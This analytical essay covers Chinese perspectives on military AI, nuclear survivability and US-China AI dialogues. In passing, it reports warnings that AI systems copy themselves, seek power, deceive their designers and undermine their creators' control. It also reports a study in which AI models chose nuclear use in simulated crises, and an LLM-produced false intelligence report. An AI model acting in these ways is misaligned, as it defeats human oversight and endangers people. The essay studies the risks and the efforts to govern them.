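Suppose that *N* is 100, *k* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.3. If the attacker finds half of the launchers (*d* = 0.5), 55 survive and about 39 warheads arrive. If AI raises *d* to 0.9, only 19 launchers survive and about 13 warheads arrive. China would then need about 290 launchers for 39 warheads to arrive again.

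The result is worse for China if the defence can stop a fixed number of warheads rather than a fixed share. If the US has enough interceptors to stop 16 warheads, 39 get through when China launches 55, but only three get through when it launches 19. This is why Chinese specialists object to a defence that looks small beside their whole arsenal.

In this example, fear about what might happen in a crisis leads China to build 190 more launchers in peacetime. American analysts can count the launchers but cannot see why China built them. They may conclude that China wants parity and recommend more sensors and interceptors, which would again cut the number of arriving warheads. China may build even if AI turns out to work less well than it fears, because silos and missiles take years to build and a planner who thinks that *d* might reach 0.9 has a reason to start now.

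China's nuclear build-up fits part of this account. Hui Zhang estimates that China has 620 warheads and has built some 320 missile silos since 2020, mainly because it fears for its nuclear force's survival. But according to Zhang, China decided on the scale of the build-up during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16, before Xi called for military intelligentization at the 2017 Party congress. AI is therefore unlikely to have started the build-up, though it could give China a reason to continue it.

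Some Chinese specialists doubt that AI will make the force so easy to destroy. A 2020 article that Richter cites argues that drones with conventional explosives are ineffective against reinforced silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Launchers can hide in mountain caves, and no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans. AI could also help the side hiding its launchers, for example by planning when to move them and where to put decoys. In the calculation, lowering *d* from 0.9 to 0.7 would roughly double the number of arriving warheads, from 13 to 26, with no new launchers.

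Zhao doubts that technical fears are the main cause. American capabilities improved gradually, and China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 or after George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Silos are also a more expensive response to interceptors than missiles that manoeuvre or carry decoys. Shortly before foreign researchers discovered the silos, senior Chinese experts were still arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible. When the discovery became public, state media said that the silos were windmills, although the government could have blamed American weapons.

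According to Zhao, Xi wants a larger arsenal mainly for its political effect. It is meant to persuade a "strong enemy", meaning the United States, to accept a peaceful and stable relationship with China. In a later essay, summarised in Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao wrote that the broader aim was to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance".

Zhang and Zhao agree more than this suggests, since Zhao accepts that many silos could help prevent a disarming first strike. But their accounts have different implications for AI. Limits on AI-assisted tracking might reduce China's demand for launchers if it is building them because it fears for its missiles, but would achieve much less if it is building them to change American attitudes. Zhao's best evidence is that the build-up surprised China's own experts, who would presumably have expected it if it had followed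 from their calculations. This isn't conclusive, because military planners may have had much gloomier secret assessments.

### AI in nuclear command

The US Defense Department says that China is developing a launch-on-warning capability, which would let it fire before incoming warheads land. In the calculation, 70 of the 100 Chinese warheads would then arrive no matter how well the attacker could find launchers, because the missiles would already have left. But China's leaders would have to decide within minutes whether a warning was real, and more launchers would not give them more time.

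They would depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use. Several Chinese experts in Richter's survey think that AI in NC3 could give leaders more time by screening large amounts of data, separating false alarms from real attacks and suggesting responses. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, agrees that AI could make NC3 faster and more resilient, though he calls AI a "double-edged sword" in a May 2026 brief, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*.

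The main danger is bad information. The contaminated data and deceived sensors that Chinese writers worry about in general can also affect warning systems, and training data for these systems is even scarcer because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Someone could also fake a video of a leader and let a foreign intelligence service find it. Jiang adds that commanders may receive more information than they can absorb. He also cites a King's College London study in which advanced AI models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises.

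Chinese writers also fear deliberate interference with NC3. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2021 that an AI-enabled cyberattack could paralyse nuclear systems too quickly for the victim to identify the attacker, increasing the pressure to launch. Jiang connects this fear with "left of launch", the American idea of disabling an enemy's missiles before they take off. AI could also help defenders find and repair weaknesses in their own networks, but some Chinese authors expect that to produce a continuing race between attack and repair.

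Jiang and some other Chinese experts see no first use as part of the solution. A country that plans to retaliate only after an attack can use a simpler command system and wait before responding, provided that enough of its missiles survive. Launch on warning reduces this advantage. A government that fires on warning can still claim that it did not attack first, but it has to rely on its sensors, and perhaps on the AI that interprets their data.

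### Fear of uncontrolled escalation

Sam Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick 2024), he reports that in almost every article that discussed escalation, the authors expected AI to make it harder to control. Most of the authors worked for the PLA or the defence industry. They wrote that faster operations leave less time to correct a mistake, and that autonomous weapons may act in ways that neither side intended. Some added that competition could lead countries to deploy systems before testing them properly. Several thought that a conventional clash would become more likely to turn nuclear.

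These scholars depart from an older and more confident Chinese view of crises. PLA guidance from 2013 held that measured escalation could help achieve political aims, and the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* also stressed controlling escalation. A country can use escalation this way only if it can stop at the level it has chosen, and AI might react too fast or too unpredictably to allow that.

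Bresnick cautions that the articles are not authoritative guidance, and in 2024 he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises. The articles are still useful evidence because many of the writers work inside the military establishment and their warnings apply to Chinese systems as well as American ones.

An incident in spring 2026 resembled the false-data scenario. During the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The US military began planning to intercept the ship. The report was false, and an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). No machine had authority to use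 force, and humans believed the report, so a rule that humans must make the decision would not have helped much.

People can misread each other even without AI. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If AI were involved, each side would also have to work out whether anyone had intended the action at all. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

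A separate danger is preventive action, in which one country attacks to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. It differs from pre-emption, in which a government strikes because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent. Li and Jiang do not treat an American lead in AI as a reason for preventive action, nor do any of the Chinese authors whom Bresnick and Richter quote.

Jiang comes closest to describing preventive thinking. He reports that "some experts", whose names and nationalities he does not give, believe AI favours the attacker so strongly that striking first guarantees victory and waiting means defeat. He presents this as a dangerous way of thinking that China and the United States should discuss. The PLA academics Rong and Hu made a similar point in their article on artificial general intelligence. Both passages concern pre-emption, so they are not evidence of preventive thinking,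 though secret documents could still contain it.

### Hegemony and the chip controls

Yi Ding of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao mainly blame Washington for these dangers. In the abstract of *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025), they argue that the United States is putting AI into conventional and then nuclear weapons to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. They expect this to damage crisis stability by provoking pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation, and to damage arms race stability by starting an AI race and making it harder for each side to judge the other's strength.

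Ding and Jiang advise China to improve its ability to fight an intelligentized war, and also to promote international rules and look for common ground with the United States. The first recommendation would have China compete in the race they describe as dangerous. They justify this as self-defence, arguing that a country could lose its deterrent if it alone exercised restraint. An American strategist could use the same argument to defend the programmes that Ding and Jiang object to.

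The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control, which Hui Zhang quotes, states that China "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". This claim makes sense only if a race requires the intention to match or surpass a rival, which would exclude a build-up for survival. China is in a race if the term means that each side builds because the other does. According to Jiang, Beijing's position is that the "unilateralism of specific countries", rather than technology itself, makes the world more dangerous.

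Jiang's brief adds some technical detail to this complaint. He notes that the American company SpaceX plans to launch 40,000 Starlink satellites, while China has fewer than 1,000 satellites of all kinds in orbit. Starlink could provide communications and intelligence in a crisis, and Jiang fears that its satellites could one day carry interceptors or jamming equipment for Golden Dome, though he offers no evidence that they already do.

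The containment argument covers the chips used to develop AI as well as weapons. A Fudan University history of American technology policy describes the restrictions of Trump's first term as targeting particular companies, such as Huawei, and particular transactions. Washington later extended them to whole categories of advanced chips.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules on renting computing power abroad. The department said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on "sensitive American technology". Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia must identify their end users, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules also add licensing requirements for chip sales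 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Washington calls such controls security measures and Chinese scholars call them containment, but the two descriptions are compatible. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a system that finds missile launchers, so a government that wants to deny China the military system has to restrict commercial AI as well. The Associated Press also describes the American ban on selling China the best AI chips as an attempt to keep an edge in the rivalry for AI predominance. That supports the Chinese view that the controls concern relative power, but not the stronger claim that their purpose is to prevent China from developing.

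### Rival accounts of who is responding to whom

American officials see China's behaviour as a cause of the competition. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, who described a "massive and deliberate buildup" toward an arsenal close to those of the United States and Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names American concern about China's build-up as a key obstacle to extending it, along with Russia's war in Ukraine. The PLA's work on drone swarms and autonomous decisions also gives the United States reasons to invest in military AI.

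Zhao returned to the problem in September 2026 in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026), arguing that each government sees its rival's strategy as dangerous and its own as a response. To judge whether a nuclear strategy is aggressive, Chinese analysts usually ask if the state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and if it aims to win a nuclear war. By those tests, the United States looks aggressive because it keeps the option of first use and its officials talk about damage limitation.

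American strategists assume that any nuclear power will use threats to get what it wants. They expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war, and China has not explained why it is expanding its arsenal. Washington presents damage limitation as a sensible use of superior capabilities, but to Chinese planners it looks like preparation to disarm China. Zhao calls some of this a classic security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe.

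Restraint by either side could ease the dilemma if the other relaxed in response. Tiedens (2026), in *Risks of Racing*, casts doubt on that, finding that Chinese perceptions of threat are "relatively inelastic" because of domestic factors and long-standing distrust. If so, an American decision to cancel some interceptors might bring little Chinese restraint, and an American build-up might provoke a smaller reaction than the survivability calculation suggests.

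The scholars' influence is uncertain too. In his 2024 study, Zhao found that Xi's consolidation of power had sidelined China's traditional nuclear experts, while the military gained more freedom to develop its forces. The scholars' arguments may therefore be sincere but explain little of what China builds. Li sees a similar problem on the American side. One interpretation is that the American experts who attend nuclear dialogues often favour strategic stability but cannot stop their government from deploying weapons that undermine it.

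## Talks with Western experts and with Washington

Chinese specialists who have little say at home can also try to influence policy through foreigners. Some of them have discussed military AI with American experts since 2019. Since 2023, leading Chinese computer scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues on the dangers of advanced AI. Diplomats call unofficial talks like these Track 2 and talks between governments Track 1.

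Most people at a Track 2 meeting are scholars, scientists, or retired officials and officers. They usually agree not to reveal who said what. Because they speak only for themselves, they can suggest a compromise or admit a weakness on their own side without committing anyone. Afterwards they brief officials at home, who are free to ignore a bad idea or present a good one as their own.

Chinese participants are less independent than this model assumes, since most of them work for state universities or institutes under Party supervision. They are therefore careful about criticising their government, especially its armed forces. But when they endorse a proposal in public, the authorities probably have no strong objection to it.

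### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At the first meeting, near Oxford, participants called for coordinated research and regulation to stop uncontrolled AI development from endangering humanity.

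They were much more specific in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five limits:

- no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance";
- no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
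- no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously;
- no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register the most powerful models and make developers prove that their systems would stay within the limits. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and access to global markets would depend on the result. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

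Besides Yao and Zhang, the Chinese signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. The Chinese signatories accepted a system that could shut a country's companies out of foreign markets. A Chinese diplomat could hardly have proposed such a system, since Chinese officials regularly denounce barriers to technology.

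IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, proposed that states prepare together for AI emergencies through an international body. It suggested that this body could later set standards for verifying that countries enforce safety rules at home. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, joined the Chinese signatories.

The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about deception by AI systems. The participants, who included Fu Ying, wrote that some systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring, and called for global red lines that outsiders could verify. They also wanted researchers to develop systems that are safe by design.

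The fifth meeting was held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The participants focused on what people might do with AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang among the signatories. The signatories' main warning was that non-state actors with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought societies were unprepared for this and expected biological misuse to follow soon.

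They asked states to recognise both dangers as a common threat and commit to working together to prevent them. Their priorities were to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on the most advanced models and build capacity to test them. They described the situation in cybersecurity as a warning about biological risks and loss of control over more autonomous systems.

The focus on criminals and terrorists makes agreement easier because it avoids accusing either government. But it leaves out states, which can already carry out sophisticated attacks. The request for stronger safeguards is also hard to meet, because Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, and users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

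The IDAIS statements also contain little about war. The Beijing limits on cyberattacks and weapons design could apply to military as well as commercial systems, but the signatories did not mention armed forces. They proposed no limits on autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, and did not discuss the chip controls that Chinese scholars regard as containment. The founders are computer scientists, who know more about deceptive models than about missile forces, and their Chinese colleagues would take a risk by proposing limits on the PLA.

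### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have discussed AI and national security since 2019. Their talks deal directly with the military questions that IDAIS avoids. Fu Ying, the Tsinghua centre's founding chair, signed three of the IDAIS statements.

Two of its participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country attacked might be unable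 to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

AsiaOne reported that Jiang proposed three measures. The first is a set of red lines under which AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare would also be protected. The second is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", without which both countries could use the phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. This matters because China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons accepts highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend.

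The third measure is a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries that one country's automated cyber defence could respond to suspicious activity, and that another country's could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. The first government could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or to say that it was still investigating.

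These proposals would reduce the danger of accidents but do little about China's main nuclear fear, which is losing the ability to retaliate. Both would bar machines from attacking NC3 on their own authority, but a president could still order the same attack. A Chinese planner with this fear has at least as much reason to worry about a deliberate attack as an accidental one. The rules would also be hard to verify, because a victim cannot tell from the damage whether a person gave the order.

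### From Geneva to the White House

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation, led by a Foreign Ministry official, complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". China's account of the meeting included this point. The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, leaving both countries free to use AI in early warning, planning and advice to leaders. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted by AsiaOne, called it an important point of agreement, even though both countries showed signs of bringing AI further into their nuclear systems.

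AI returned to the official agenda in September 2026, this time through trade officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which covers nuclear weapons, also works on AI. Trade officials can discuss company models and incident reports, but their dialogue is not a natural forum for negotiating about nuclear command.

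Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting (2026), Xi said the two countries could compete but had even more reason to cooperate, and that they should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control. Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. The governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

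*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. They restrict neither country's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control.

Asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the UN should remain the main channel. He also called the talks integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Because the dialogue is tied to the whole relationship, quarrels about other subjects could disrupt it. In July 2024, for example, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the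 United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Comparing the two governments' words

The two sides used nearly the same text in September, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Their accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
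| Name of the talks (September) | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Next session (September) | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Channel (September) | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| Human role (Shenzhen) | AI should always remain under human control | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" |
| Military use (Shenzhen) | No mention | No autonomy "for major military actions" |

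The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own version. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, only Trump uses the new term.

The American description of the Shenzhen agreement comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC a day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three versions of the commitment. Bessent first said that humans should take part in every military decision. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

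The first version is far stricter than the other two. If a commander orders an attack and sends out a hundred drones that choose their own targets, the operation satisfies the last version because a human launched it, but breaks the first because no human took part in the decisions to strike particular targets. Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", which requires less than control, since even someone who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision.

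Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting (2026) doesn't confirm any of these versions. Its only sentence on AI is Xi's remark that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The paragraph on what both sides agreed mentions only an action plan for their "constructive" relationship.

Xi may have accepted a military commitment in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a military agreement. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because China was willing to publish the nuclear commitment in 2024. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

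It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the session as set for that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next (2026). By early December neither government appears to have announced that it had happened. The leaders' conversation is a poor substitute, since the whole meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade and Iran (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

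### Whether anyone would answer the hotline

The September announcement did not specify which incidents would require a call or what one government would have to tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes these as the questions for the next session. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss") suggests that the two countries first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and with what consequences for a government that fails to report. The commentary also says that other countries should have a voice, and it does not mention weapons.

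Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would help much in a crisis. The two militaries already have one, but Chinese officials refused to take the Americans' calls when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Freeman explains that junior officers in China's rigid hierarchy cannot act on their own, and that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response. Settling on one "may take days if not longer", but leaders might have only minutes in the incidents that Sisson and Jiang describe.

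A warning can be useful even if nobody replies. If an American system misbehaves, Washington could tell Beijing that the operation was unauthorised, and Chinese leaders could consider that while they decide what to do. Freeman's objection is more serious when the system is Chinese, because an official in Beijing would need permission to send the warning. Rules agreed in advance might help by letting an officer report listed types of incident without a new political decision. But they would not make the message believable, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also have a reason to call it an accident.

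### How far Track 2 has influenced policy

Chinese officials have heard these experts' ideas. After the 2024 Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. FAR.AI's founder was a signatory, so this is a friendly account. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, which relays a Financial Times report, described officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. Yuyuan Tantian's author spoke to a central participant in Track 2 talks and to people close to the Chinese negotiators.

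Some of the scientists also advise the state. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, found that Yao, Xue and Fu were among the people behind it. They can reach Chinese officials without a foreign meeting, which makes the effect of the meetings harder to identify.

Official language sometimes resembles the experts' statements. In March 2024 the IDAIS signatories warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power, and in September China's internet regulator named both dangers in its safety framework. The Shanghai statement said that some AI systems were able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 resembles that statement but goes further, saying that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. But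 these ideas were common in AI safety research long before IDAIS existed, and Chinese regulators could have taken them from published papers.

The American government's public request is a more obvious source of the 2024 nuclear commitment than Track 2 talks. The United States had adopted the same principle for its own forces in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. Track 2 talks may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing.

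The incident channel looks like a better case because Jiang and Sisson published their proposals about two weeks before the White House meeting, but that left very little time for an article to change policy. Lonergan also writes that American officials proposed an arrangement in New York for reporting incidents. Participants could have briefed both governments earlier, but there is no public evidence that they did. The channel also differs from Jiang's proposal. He wanted a military hotline, and neither government has said that its armed forces will operate the new channel.

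The dialogues' influence could be proved only if an official credited one of them or a policy copied an idea found nowhere else. The most unusual IDAIS proposals are an international audit tied to market access and a requirement to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, and China has adopted neither. The two governments also have not agreed on a definition of human control, which Jiang proposed two months before they gave very different accounts of Shenzhen.
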